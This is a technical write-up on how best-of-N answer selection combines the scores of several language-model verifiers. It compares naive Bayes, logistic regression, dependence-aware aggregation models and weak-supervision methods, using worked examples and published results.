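A naive Bayes classifier estimates each input's error rates separately and multiplies the probabilities as if the inputs were independent. Weaver's last step does this with verifiers' votes. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both produce a weighted vote, but logistic regression chooses all the weights together to best fit the labels.

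*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression and naive Bayes when both learn from true labels. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate, because it converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes is also linear. But naive Bayes can approach its own limiting accuracy with far fewer examples. With n inputs, it may need a number of examples that grows only with log n, provided that most inputs carry some information about the label, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. Naive Bayes needs fewer because it estimates each error rate by counting.

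Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes was often more accurate with few examples, and logistic regression usually matched or beat it with more. The exceptions were mostly small datasets, where the training set may never have been large enough.

Verifier data can fall on either side of the crossover. When Lee and colleagues trained both classifiers on true labels for 5% of questions, logistic regression selected answers better in six of ten settings and naive Bayes did in the other four. The comparison is confounded because naive Bayes received binary votes, made by splitting each verifier's scores at their median, while logistic regression received the original scores.

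FUSE applies naive Bayes within each triplet, then trains a logistic regression on the averaged results. The regression therefore loses the advantage over naive Bayes that Ng and Jordan proved. With plenty of data, a cross-entropy fit moves towards the average label for each set of votes. That average is the real share of correct answers if the labels are true, but with pseudo-labels it is only the estimate computed in the pseudo-labelling step.

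### Three copies against one independent verifier

Suppose half the answers are correct and three of four verifiers are identical copies with an accuracy of 0.7. The fourth is independent of them and has an accuracy of 0.8. The copies accept an answer and the fourth rejects it.

The three copies provide only one piece of evidence, so the true probability that the answer is correct is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

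Naive Bayes counts the copies three times:

0.7³ × 0.2 / (0.7³ × 0.2 + 0.3³ × 0.8) = 0.76.

The triplet average falls in between, at 0.66. The triplet made up of the copies gives 0.93, and each of the three triplets that include the fourth verifier gives 0.58. The average still favours the wrong side, even though every accuracy in the calculation is correct.

| Source of the estimate | Combined weight of the copies | Weight of the fourth verifier | Probability that the answer is correct |
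|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.85 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.54 | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| Triplet average | 1.80 | 1.12 | 0.66 |

All three rows are weighted votes. Because the copies always agree, only four vote patterns can occur, and two weights are enough to match any of these sets of probabilities. A logistic regression fitted to the naive Bayes labels returns 0.76, and one fitted to the triplet averages returns 0.66, so the form of the classifier does not rule out either mistake.

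The same regression fitted on true labels would correct the error, because only 37% of the answers with this vote pattern would be labeled "correct". According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the weights learned by logistic regression may compensate for a false assumption of independence, for example when inputs are redundant.

The mistake does not always change which answer comes first. In this example, 31% of answers get all four votes, and those answers rank highest in every row of the table. The weights matter when the pool has no such answer and the choice is between answers that only the copies accept, which are right 37% of the time, and answers that only the fourth verifier accepts, which are right 63% of the time. With 33 verifiers, few answers are likely to get every vote, so the weights matter more often.

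FUSE would do worse than the table suggests, because it has to estimate the accuracies from the votes. The covariance between two copies is 1, and between a copy and the fourth verifier it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Setting u = 1 for each copy and 0.24 for the fourth verifier fits these covariances exactly, so FUSE estimates that the copies are always right and that the fourth verifier has an accuracy of 0.62. The pseudo-label for the answer is then 1, and the logistic regression fits it as closely as its penalty allows.

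### What other classifiers assume

FUSE accepts any family of classifiers, so we could choose one with a different bias, such as one that forbids negative weights. If every verifier scores answer A above answer B, such a classifier can't rank A below B. This restriction seems sensible with 33 verifiers and 100 answers, because an unrestricted fit may give a good verifier a negative weight by chance.

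But a negative weight can be correct even for a verifier that is better than random. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example with three judges whose votes depend on each other. After we reverse the votes of the two judges that are usually wrong, the three have balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.86. When the first and third accept an answer, the odds that it is correct are about 177 to 1 if the second rejects it, but only 21 to 1 if the second accepts it. The best weight on the second judge is about −2.1. A classifier restricted to non-negative weights could at best give that judge a weight of zero.

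An additive model replaces each verifier's weight with a curve, so the effect of a score need not be proportional to its size. For independent verifiers with continuous scores, this is the exact form of the true log-odds:

log-odds = constant + Σ_i log(density of score V_i among correct answers / density among wrong answers).

Each term is a straight line only in special cases, such as normally distributed scores with the same variance for correct and wrong answers. An additive model could represent that the earlier verifier's middle scores were more reliable than its top ones, but it could not learn this from FUSE's pseudo-labels because the middle and top bins receive the same vote.

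Decision trees can express interactions, such as counting a copy's vote only if the original verifier rejected the answer. A deep enough tree on the votes reproduces every pseudo-label and so makes the same choice as direct argmax. A shallow tree averages the pseudo-labels in each leaf, so all answers in the top leaf tie. Trees also don't extrapolate beyond their last split. For the earlier verifier with unreliable top scores, a tree that splits only at the acceptance threshold would match direct argmax. It would avoid the loss from logistic regression there, but would also miss the gain when the top scores are reliable.

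The classifier can be fitted separately for each question or once for a whole batch, in which case every question shares the same verifier weights. If the batch also shares a single intercept, a verifier can get a large weight just because its scores distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Giving each question its own intercept while sharing the verifier weights would reduce this bias. The intercepts themselves do not affect the ranking of answers within a question.

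### Modelling dependence before the fit

A logistic regression inherits the errors that dependence causes in the pseudo-labels, so a more direct remedy is to model the dependence when computing them. Three methods do this.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) adds a layer of hidden variables between the true label and the classifiers. Each classifier copies one hidden variable, with some noise. Errors in different hidden variables are unrelated, but classifiers that copy the same variable share its errors.

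The method finds the groups from r_ij, the covariance between classifiers i and j. If four classifiers i, j, k and l have different teachers, r_ij × r_kl = r_il × r_kj, because both products equal u_i × u_j × u_k × u_l. For every pair i and j, the method sums the absolute difference between the two products over all k and l. A large total suggests that i and j share a teacher. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. The independence-based method runs twice, first within each group to estimate the teacher's votes and then across the teachers to estimate the true labels.

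This method would not detect the three copies in our four-verifier example, because the two products are always equal when three of the four classifiers share a teacher, as Jaffe and colleagues prove. Adding a fifth verifier, independent of the rest and also with an accuracy of 0.8, makes the copies detectable. For two copies and the two independent verifiers, one product is 1 × 0.36 and the other is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06. Once the method groups the copies and treats them as one verifier, the remaining covariances of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36 give the correct accuracies of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Without the grouping, the least-squares fit would still put the copies at almost 1 and the other two at about 0.63.

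Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on data from a competition to detect cancer mutations, with about 100 classifiers and more than 100,000 items per dataset. The table shows balanced error in percent.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Independence, estimated error rates | Independence, true error rates | Hidden teachers | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
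| S2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| S3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The third and fourth columns are the same, so knowing every classifier's true error rates did not help a method that assumed independence. Better estimates of individual verifiers' accuracy may likewise do little for FUSE if dependence among verifiers is the main problem.

The approach works less well when one group dominates. In simulations with 20 classifiers and 10,000 items, its accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the dependent group had more than six members. Beyond that size, it often failed to find the right groups. When Lee and colleagues applied it to language-model verifiers, it beat Dawid and Skene's method in eight of ten settings but fell short of the naive ensemble in all ten. One likely reason is that products of covariances are very noisy with only 100 answers. Another is that the dependence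 between verifiers may not follow separate groups.

Researchers still use and extend the model. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies it to particle collider data. *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (2024) adapts it to continuous scores, which would make thresholds unnecessary.

The Ising approach, published in early 2026, replaces groups with a coupling for every pair of verifiers, a number that raises or lowers the chance that both accept the same item. If the couplings are the same for both true labels, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the log-odds are again a weighted vote, with adjusted weights. Logistic regression can therefore be the right model family even when the verifiers are dependent. If the couplings differ between the labels, the log-odds also contain a term for each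 pair of votes, which a weighted vote leaves out.

The same paper proves that this second case can be serious. In its example, each judge is better than random, but the judges tend to vote together on one of the two labels, usually correctly but sometimes not. Under weights that assume independence, their agreement counts as overwhelming evidence whether it is right or wrong, so errors persist on a fixed share of items however many judges there are. A rule based on how strongly the judges agree, in either direction, makes almost no errors.

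The experiments used six language-model judges and no true labels for training. Accuracy on three tasks was as follows.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a summary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

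These gains are larger than those from weighting the judges under independence. But the models were trained on 1,000 to 3,000 items, and the most flexible version has only 43 parameters for six judges. With 33 verifiers, it has 1,123 parameters, far too many to estimate from the 100 answers to one question. Pooling answers across questions would provide enough data, but differences between questions could then look like dependence between verifiers. The theory also applies to the exact probabilities, while the experiments use an approximate fitting procedure that may not find them.

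The energy-based ensemble of Maymon and colleagues makes the fewest assumptions about the dependence. It builds on *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016), which used the fact that, for yes-or-no votes, the model of Dawid and Skene is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network, with one hidden unit. Maymon and colleagues extend the equivalence to more than two classes and add layers that transform the votes before they reach this unit. The layers are meant to remove dependence while keeping information about the true label. On an ensemble of handwritten-digit classifiers, the largest mutual information between two classifiers, given the true label, fell from 0.83 at the input to 0.31 after the layers.

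The network averaged 80.6% accuracy across eight datasets, compared with 79.8% for Dawid and Skene's method. Most of the gain came from two datasets, and the best single classifier did better than the network on six of the eight. The network's clearest success was on a dataset in which one classifier was an expert on two classes and guessed on the rest. The network reached 96.6% accuracy on those two classes, compared with 89.3% for Dawid and Skene's method and 54.8% for majority vote. The network might help in the same way when a verifier is reliable only on certain kinds of answer, but the paper does not test language-model verifiers.

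### Whether better pseudo-labels make the fit unnecessary

If a dependence model gave the true probability that each answer is correct given the votes, no classifier using only those votes could do better than directly selecting the answer with the highest probability. A logistic regression could do worse, because it might be unable to represent the improved pseudo-labels.

Suppose, for example, that half the answers are correct, that a hidden teacher judges answers correctly 70% of the time, and that each of three verifiers matches the teacher's vote 90% of the time. If exactly two verifiers accept an answer, it is correct with probability 0.66. If all three accept it, the probability rises only to 0.70, because even knowing the teacher's vote for certain would give no more than 0.70. Assuming that the verifiers' errors are independent would give 0.88 when all three accept.

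If we add a second teacher of the same quality, with three verifiers of its own, we can compare two answers that each get four of the six votes.

| Answer | Accepted in first group | Accepted in second group | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.79 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.55 |

Direct argmax on the true probabilities returns A. A logistic regression fitted to the same probabilities gives all six verifiers equal weight, because the two groups are interchangeable and so are the verifiers within each group. A and B therefore tie, and a random choice between them is right only 67% of the time. Adding pairs of votes as inputs would let the classifier separate the two answers, but it would be recovering information already in the pseudo-labels.

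All three dependence-aware methods predict directly from their own estimates, without a second classifier. Adding one might help if the estimates were noisy, since a dependence model has many parameters and a logistic regression can average out some of the resulting errors. None of the three papers tests this or measures Best-of-N selection.

It is also unclear how much accuracy can be gained by modelling the votes better. *CARE* (2026) models traits such as verbosity and formality that sway several judges at once, and according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) it reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. But the same paper found that established aggregation methods closed at most 11% of the gap between its panel and what independent judges could achieve, even with access to the true labels. The best single judge beat the whole panel. If other sets of verifiers overlap as much,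 neither better pseudo-labels nor a classifier fitted to the same votes can recover most of the missing accuracy.

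## Information that the pseudo-labels did not use

No rule with the same information about the answers can do better than direct argmax, but a classifier with an extra input, such as how many other samples reached the same result, could. Lee and colleagues give such inputs, called auxiliary covariates, as their third reason for fitting a classifier, though their experiments include none. The closest evidence comes from weak supervision, a field that trains classifiers on estimated labels, and from a small model that imitates Weaver.

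### Separating tied answers

In this example, the same three verifiers, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, check answers to a question where half the answers are correct. Only the most accurate verifier accepts answers A and B, so both have a pseudo-label of 0.72, and direct argmax has to choose between them at random.

Suppose we can also check each answer for a feature that 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong answers have, and that the feature is unrelated to the verifiers' mistakes. Having the feature multiplies the odds of being correct by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and lacking it multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If A has the feature and B lacks it, A is correct with probability 0.89 and B with probability 0.56. Choosing A instead of picking between them at random raises the chance of being right from 72% to 89%.

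The feature can also reverse a ranking. An answer that the first and third verifiers accept has a pseudo-label of 0.85, but without the feature its probability of being correct falls to 0.74, below that of A.

### What a fit can learn about the extra input

In this example we knew how often correct and wrong answers have the feature. A fitted classifier has to learn these frequencies from the pseudo-labels, and what it learns depends on its other inputs.

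If the classifier is given the three votes as well as the feature, it learns nothing useful about the feature. The pseudo-label depends only on the votes, and here a logistic regression on the votes already reproduces it exactly. A cross-entropy fit therefore gives the feature a weight of zero, and A and B stay tied. FUSE's own objective does not determine the weight, because adding any amount between −0.94 and +0.94 to the log-odds of answers with the feature changes no prediction. Helpful and harmful weights in that range therefore score equally well.

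FUSE's regression takes the original scores instead of the votes, and it can't exactly reproduce the effect of the thresholds. A covariate could gain some weight by compensating for this, and that weight would partly measure how well the covariate stands in for the thresholds rather than how well it predicts correctness.

The result is better if the classifier sees only the feature. Let m₁ be the average pseudo-label of correct answers and m₀ that of wrong ones. If the feature and the votes are independent once the true label is fixed, the average pseudo-label of answers with a given value of the feature is

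m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) × P(correct | feature).

The fitted probability rises with the true probability, so the fit gets the order right but compresses the scale. In the example, m₁ is 0.835 and m₀ is 0.165. The fit gives 0.67 for answers with the feature and 0.39 for those without, whereas the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.33. We can undo the compression without any labels, because m₁ and m₀ can be calculated from the verifiers' error rates.

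A classifier that sees only the feature ignores the verifiers, so we have to put the two sources of evidence back together:

log-odds = log-odds from the votes + log-odds from the feature − log-odds of the overall share of correct answers.

This gives 0.89 for A and 0.56 for B, as it should. The procedure differs from FUSE's, which gives every input to a single classifier and chooses by its output.

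Another option is to extend the EM algorithm. Dawid and Skene's method uses one share of correct answers for all items, and we can replace that share with a classifier that predicts it from each item's features. Each round refits the classifier to the current probabilities and then combines its predictions with the votes. In the example, with the error rates known, the estimate for answers with the feature is 0.67 after the first round and 0.72 after the second, and it converges to 0.75. Raykar and colleagues' work on learning from crowds (2010) is an early version of this idea. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) groups it with Dawid and Skene's method among the crowdsourcing models that use EM.

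If the covariate is a single number, it is even simpler to treat it as one more verifier. The pseudo-labels then contain its information, so direct argmax can use it without a classifier. Fitting a classifier is therefore best justified for inputs that are hard to turn into a vote, such as text.

### Agreement among the sampled answers

How often the other samples reach the same final answer is a promising covariate, because it can be computed from the existing samples and isn't available to the verifiers. In Lee and colleagues' example prompt, a verifier reads the problem and one candidate solution at a time.

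Agreement carries information about correctness. In their data, majority vote is more accurate than a random pick for both Llama models on all five benchmarks and on the olympiad problems. The gain is smallest for the 70B model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 1.5 points (82.6% to 84.1%), and largest for the 8B model on MATH500, at 19.7 points. These figures show how much agreement helps on its own, but not how much it adds to the verifiers' scores.

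Lee and colleagues grade each response by its final answer, so responses with the same final answer are either all correct or all incorrect. FUSE also does not use this constraint. Its pseudo-labels depend only on the verifier scores, so they can give one response ending in "12" a 0.9 probability of being correct and another a probability of 0.2, even though both must have the same true label.

Suppose 20 responses end in "12" and 10 end in "15". One of these two answers is right, and both seem equally likely before we look at any scores. A single verifier with an accuracy of 0.7 accepts 13 of the first group and 5 of the second. All 18 accepted responses have the same pseudo-label, so direct argmax returns "12" with probability 13/18, or 72%.

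Pooling the verdicts within each group gives much stronger evidence. Each acceptance multiplies the odds for that group's final answer by 0.7 / 0.3, and each rejection divides them by the same amount. "12" has six more acceptances than rejections, so its odds are (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. For "15", the acceptances and rejections cancel. The probability that "12" is right is then 99.4%.

This figure assumes that the verifier makes unrelated mistakes on different responses with the same final answer. If the verifier judged mainly by the final answer, its 20 verdicts on responses with the answer "12" would give little more information than one verdict.

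A common way to combine agreement with a verifier is to add up the scores of all responses with the same final answer and return the answer with the highest total. This gives popularity a lot of weight. If the verifier accepts 30% of 60 responses with a wrong answer and 80% of 20 responses with the right answer, the wrong answer has the higher total, 18 to 16. Adding log-odds instead of scores picks the right answer here, because the 42 rejections count against the wrong one.

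It is difficult to learn from a single question how much weight to give agreement among responses. If 100 responses contain only four different final answers, the fit effectively has four data points. On questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, the best weight may be negative. Pooling questions gives a more stable weight, but it will be too high for some questions and too low for others.

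Agreement and verifier scores may also favor the same wrong answers. A wrong answer that many samples reach probably comes from a mistake that is easy to make, and a verifier with similar training may accept the same mistake. The calculation with m₁ and m₀ would then overstate the value of agreement.

### Confidence, question type and hidden states

The generator's own confidence is another candidate. Lee and colleagues had it for Humanity's Last Exam, because their example prompt has the generator end each response with a confidence between 0% and 100%. FUSE does not use this number as an input, but if the verifiers received the whole response, their scores may already reflect some of its information.

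The verifiers' written comments are also available, but FUSE keeps only the scores. The example verification prompt asks for a brief analysis that opens with "VERIFIED" or "NOT VERIFIED" and mentions a concrete check, followed by a score from 0 to 5. Two verifiers may both give a 4 even though one derived the result again and the other only confirmed the units.

The type of question is the same for every answer in the pool, so adding it as an ordinary input raises or lowers all the answers' scores together and leaves their order unchanged. It helps only through interactions that let a verifier's weight depend on the type, for example by giving a reward model trained on mathematics more weight on algebra than on history. With 33 verifiers and five types, there are 165 weights to fit instead of 33, which requires pooling many questions. Lee and colleagues' sample from Humanity's Last Exam has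 181 multiple-choice questions and 468 with short exact answers, and a verifier's reliability could easily differ between the two.

The generator's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while writing an answer, might reveal uncertainty that the text doesn't show. They are available only for models whose weights are accessible, and each answer has many of them. If there are more inputs than answers, a linear fit without a penalty can usually match every pseudo-label, and it then selects the same answer as direct argmax. With 100 answers to a question, even a few hundred hidden values are too many unless we add a strong penalty or combine answers from several questions. Using too many features computed from the text causes the same problem.

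### Label models and end models

Weak supervision predates today's language models, but its procedure is close to FUSE's. Users collect easily obtained but unreliable sources of labels, such as keyword rules, databases and crowd workers. A label model combines their votes into a probability for each item, which corresponds to a pseudo-label. Users then train an end model to predict these probabilities from the raw data, such as the full sentence or image. Comparing the two models' accuracy shows how much the extra input adds.

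*Snorkel* (2017) introduced a widely used system of this kind. Its users write labelling functions, short programs that each vote on an item or abstain. The end model minimises the expected loss under the label model's probabilities. With log loss, this is cross-entropy with p̂ as the target. The table gives results in percent for four tasks of finding relations in text. Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct, recall is the share of correct items that are accepted, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

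| Task | Label model: precision | recall | F1 | End model: precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 78.6 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 87.0 | 39.2 | 54.1 |
| Pain in health records | 77.1 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 81.4 |
| Chemicals causing disease | 52.3 | 30.4 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 54.3 | 45.3 |
| Spouses in news articles | 53.5 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 61.6 | 54.2 |

The end model's F1 was higher on three tasks and lower on spouses. Most of the gain came from recall. In one example, none of the 33 labelling functions voted on a sentence linking magnesium to muscle weakness, but the end model identified the link from the text.

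The text mattered more than careful weighting of the votes. The same end model reached an F1 of 48.6 on chemical reactions when trained on a plain average of the votes, compared with 33.8 for the label model alone. Training it on the label model's probabilities raised its F1 to 54.1.

*Snorkel* also tested end models that shared no inputs with the labelling functions. In one task, the functions used radiologists' written reports and the end model used only the X-ray images. It reached an AUC of 72.0%, compared with 76.2% for the same kind of model trained on hand labels. In another, crowd workers voted on the sentiment of tweets and the end model used the tweets themselves. It reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% with hand labels. These results support the calculation for a classifier that uses only the feature, because they show that a classifier can learn to use one source of information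 from pseudo-labels based on another.

*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared many more combinations on 22 datasets, 14 of them for classification. The next table uses MeTaL, a label model that estimates the sources' accuracies by a form of matrix completion. The end model is a logistic regression, as in FUSE, but it takes features of the data as input instead of the votes. For text, these features come from BERT, a pretrained language model. The last column shows the same regression trained on true labels.

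| Dataset and measure | Label model alone | Regression on its probabilities | Regression on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam, F1 | 7.1 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Yelp reviews, accuracy | 68.3 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| AG News topics, accuracy | 62.3 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
| TREC question types, accuracy | 57.6 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| Chemicals causing disease, F1 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| Spouses in news articles, F1 | 46.6 | 22.2 | not available |

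The regression did better than the label model on 11 of the 14 classification datasets, and its average score was 68.1, compared with 58.4 for the label model. It did worse on the last three datasets in the table.

On the chemical–disease task, the label model beat even the regression trained on true labels. Better pseudo-labels could not have closed this gap, because the votes contained information that the regression could not extract from the text. An end model that replaces the votes has to make up for that lost information. Of all the methods tested on this dataset, the two with the best results were label models alone.

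The end model had done better on the same task in *Snorkel*. One possible reason is that the researchers hid half of a database of known chemical–disease links and tested only on pairs missing from the other half. The votes then had less information to draw on, so reading the text helped more.

Results were more evenly split for sequence tagging, in which a model marks names and other terms in a sentence. With majority vote as the label model, a fine-tuned BERT end model improved F1 on four of the eight datasets and reduced it on the other four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an end model can easily overfit when the labels are noisy and incomplete.

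One label model in these tests, a conditional hidden Markov model, uses BERT's representation of the text when it combines the votes. Its average F1 was 66.3, compared with 61.9 for a hidden Markov model that uses only the votes. Training a BERT end model on its output raised the average by only 0.2 points, to 66.5, and training a smaller network from scratch lowered it to 63.0. We would expect this if an end model helps by adding information that the label model did not use, rather than through the fitting itself.

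Joint models train the label model and the end model together. Denoise, the joint model that Zhang and colleagues tested on classification, averaged 65.8, slightly less than the logistic regression in the table.

### How far this carries over to Best-of-N

Much of the gain in weak supervision comes from items with few or no votes. In *Snorkel*'s four relation tasks and its X-ray task, the average item received 1.2 to 2.3 votes, although each task had 11 to 33 labelling functions. A lack of votes probably also explains the label model's very low F1 on SMS spam. In Best-of-N, every verifier normally scores every answer, so there are few missing votes to make up for.

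The amount of data also differs. The four relation tasks each had between about 8,000 and 226,000 training items, whereas FUSE has 50 or 100 answers for a single question.

F1 is also a poor guide to selection, because it rises when a model accepts more of the correct items, and Best-of-N needs only one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues similarly argue that when there are many candidates, a verifier can miss some correct answers as long as the ones it accepts are reliable. On the chemical–disease task, *Snorkel*'s end model had a higher F1 than the label model but lower precision (39% versus 52%). Its highest-ranked items may still have been more reliable than the label model's, but overall F1 doesn't show whether they were.

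Finally, labelling functions are usually crude. A keyword rule ignores most of a sentence, so an end model that uses the whole sentence can add a lot of information. Language-model verifiers, however, have already processed the answer's text. The pseudo-labelling step uses only their scores, but giving the text to a classifier helps only if the classifier detects something the verifiers missed.

### Weaver's distilled model

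Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model of this kind, though their aim was to save computation. They used ModernBERT-Large, a language model with 396 million parameters, to predict Weaver's pseudo-label from the question and response together, without the verifiers' scores. At selection time, it replaces an ensemble of verifiers with up to 72 billion parameters each and reduces the computation needed for verification by 99.97%.

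The full ensemble selects the answer with the highest pseudo-label, and the student is a predictor fitted to those same pseudo-labels with only text as input. Comparing them is therefore one of the closest available comparisons between direct selection and selection by a fitted classifier. The first three results columns give selection accuracies for the student, trained on different shares of the data, and for the full ensemble.

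| Benchmark | Student, 5% of data | Student, 80% of data | Full ensemble | Student's share of the ensemble's accuracy | Student's share of its gain over one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.4% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 97.9% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 98.1% | 95% |
| MMLU College | 83.5% | 93.1% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 85% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.2% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 97.3% | 88% |

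The student scored below the ensemble on all four benchmarks, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. These gaps are small for the size of the test. The 80:20 split between training and evaluation leaves 100 MATH500 questions for evaluation, so a two-point gap there is two questions. But the gaps all go in the same direction, and a second student, trained on the naive ensemble's averages, also scored below its own ensemble on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.4 points.

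The paper describes the result as 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy in the abstract, 98.7% of the accuracy gains in the introduction, and 98.2% of the gains in a figure caption. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the reported accuracies, match the claim about accuracy much better than the claims about gains. The difference matters because a single sample is already 78% accurate on MATH500, so a student that learned nothing would keep more than 80% of the ensemble's accuracy there but none of its gain.

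The student also needed a lot of data. When trained on 5% of the data (25 questions and 2,500 responses on MATH500), it selected about as well as a random pick on all four benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, it reached only 52.7% with 20% of the data and 63.1% with half. A text-based classifier fitted to the answers to one question would have far less data.

This experiment replaces the verifiers' scores with text and does not test using both together. A student that is slightly worse than the ensemble could still improve it if the two made different mistakes, and combining their log-odds would test this. The gain might be small, because the student learned to copy the ensemble's judgments, including its errors.

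### Inputs that carry the verifiers' bias

The calculation that justified learning from a covariate assumed that the covariate was unrelated to the verifiers' mistakes. That assumption can fail for answer length. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn to favour them too.

Suppose that long and short answers to a question are equally likely to be correct, but the verifiers' bias raises the average pseudo-label to 0.6 for long answers and lowers it to 0.4 for short ones. A classifier fitted to these pseudo-labels with length as its input gives long answers odds of 1.5 to 1 of being correct and short ones 1 to 1.5. Multiplying these odds by the odds from the verifiers' votes counts the bias twice. A short answer with a pseudo-label of 0.75 falls to 0.67 and a long one with 0.70 rises to 0.78, which reverses their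 order even though length doesn't predict correctness.

Knowing the length could also help remove the bias. If we were sure that length was unrelated to correctness, we could divide the odds of long answers by 1.5 and multiply those of short ones by 1.5. The short answer would then rise to 0.82 and the long one would fall to 0.61. In that case, the correct adjustment has the opposite sign from the one the fit learns. We can't tell from the pseudo-labels alone which adjustment to use, because they look the same whether long answers are better or the verifiers are merely biased toward them.

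A modest number of true labels would help. With 50 long and 50 short answers, each from a different question, the difference between their shares of correct answers has a standard error of about 10 points, just enough to distinguish a real gap of 20 points from none. But this comparison could mislead, because harder questions tend to need longer answers. Long answers could be wrong more often overall even if the longer answers to any given question are better. Measuring length relative to the other answers to the same question avoids this problem.

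Length can also lower an answer's scores. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, 8.6% of verifier scores were missing on Humanity's Last Exam and 4.2% on the olympiad problems. Limits on response length and context were among the main causes on both, along with failed calls and safety refusals on Humanity's Last Exam. Lee and colleagues replaced every missing score with 0, the score for a completely wrong answer. Several verifiers may hit the limits on the same long answer, and their zeros then look like independent evidence that it is wrong.

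How a missing score is handled can change a pseudo-label substantially. In the example with three verifiers, suppose the best one returns no score and the other two accept the answer. The pseudo-label is 0.28 if the missing score counts as a rejection, and 0.78 if that verifier is left out, as weak supervision does with a labelling function that abstains.

A classifier could take an extra input that marks which scores are missing, but fitting it to these pseudo-labels would only teach it that a missing score means a wrong answer. The step that computes the pseudo-labels has to handle missing scores correctly, and that change would help direct argmax just as much.

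## What the published experiments measure

Lee and colleagues measured how often the complete FUSE method returns a correct answer. They did not hold the pseudo-labels fixed and change only the selection rule, so any evidence on whether fitting a classifier helps must come from comparisons between whole methods, which differ in several ways.

### The three test beds

The first test bed reuses the data that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released for Weaver. It has 100 answers per question from each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with scores from up to 33 open-source verifiers. The questions come from GPQA, GPQA Diamond, MATH500, MMLU and MMLU Pro. The MMLU sample covers only college-level science, mathematics, computer science and medicine, and the MMLU Pro sample is 500 questions drawn at random from 12,000. Only 16 verifiers scored the 8B model's answers, so FUSE averages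 over 560 triplets of verifiers for those answers instead of thousands.

For the second, Lee and colleagues started with 2,477 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and removed 394 that need images. They requested 100 answers to each remaining question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They kept the first 50 answers to every question that had at least 50 successful responses and at least one correct answer. This left 649 questions, including 141 in mathematics and 110 in the humanities and social sciences. Seven models acted as verifiers, from Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-5.2.

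The third test bed has 123 problems adapted from the shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 generated 50 answers to each problem, and nine open models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 itself, scored them. Llama 3.3 70B also judges its own answers in the first test bed. A model that checks its own work may repeat the mistake it made when answering.

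A program graded the multiple-choice answers in the two new test beds, and a language model compared short answers with the reference solution. Lee and colleagues checked about a quarter of the responses by hand. When a selection rule ties several answers for first place, they score it by the fraction of those answers that are correct. This equals the expected score from picking among them at random, so luck does not affect how ties are scored.

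Three of the competing methods use true labels for 5% of the questions, which is 25 questions in MATH500 but only about six of the olympiad problems.

### Selection accuracy

The table gives selection accuracy in percent. The best verifier is the single verifier with the highest balanced accuracy, and identifying it requires true labels.

| Test | Pass@1 | Naive ensemble | Best verifier | FUSE | Weaver | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
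|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 8B | 28.3 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 47.1 | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 28.3 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 34.3 | 37.5 |
| MATH500, 8B | 49.9 | 75.2 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| MMLU, 8B | 64.1 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 77.8 |
| MMLU Pro, 8B | 46.6 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| GPQA, 70B | 42.9 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
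| GPQA Diamond, 70B | 42.3 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
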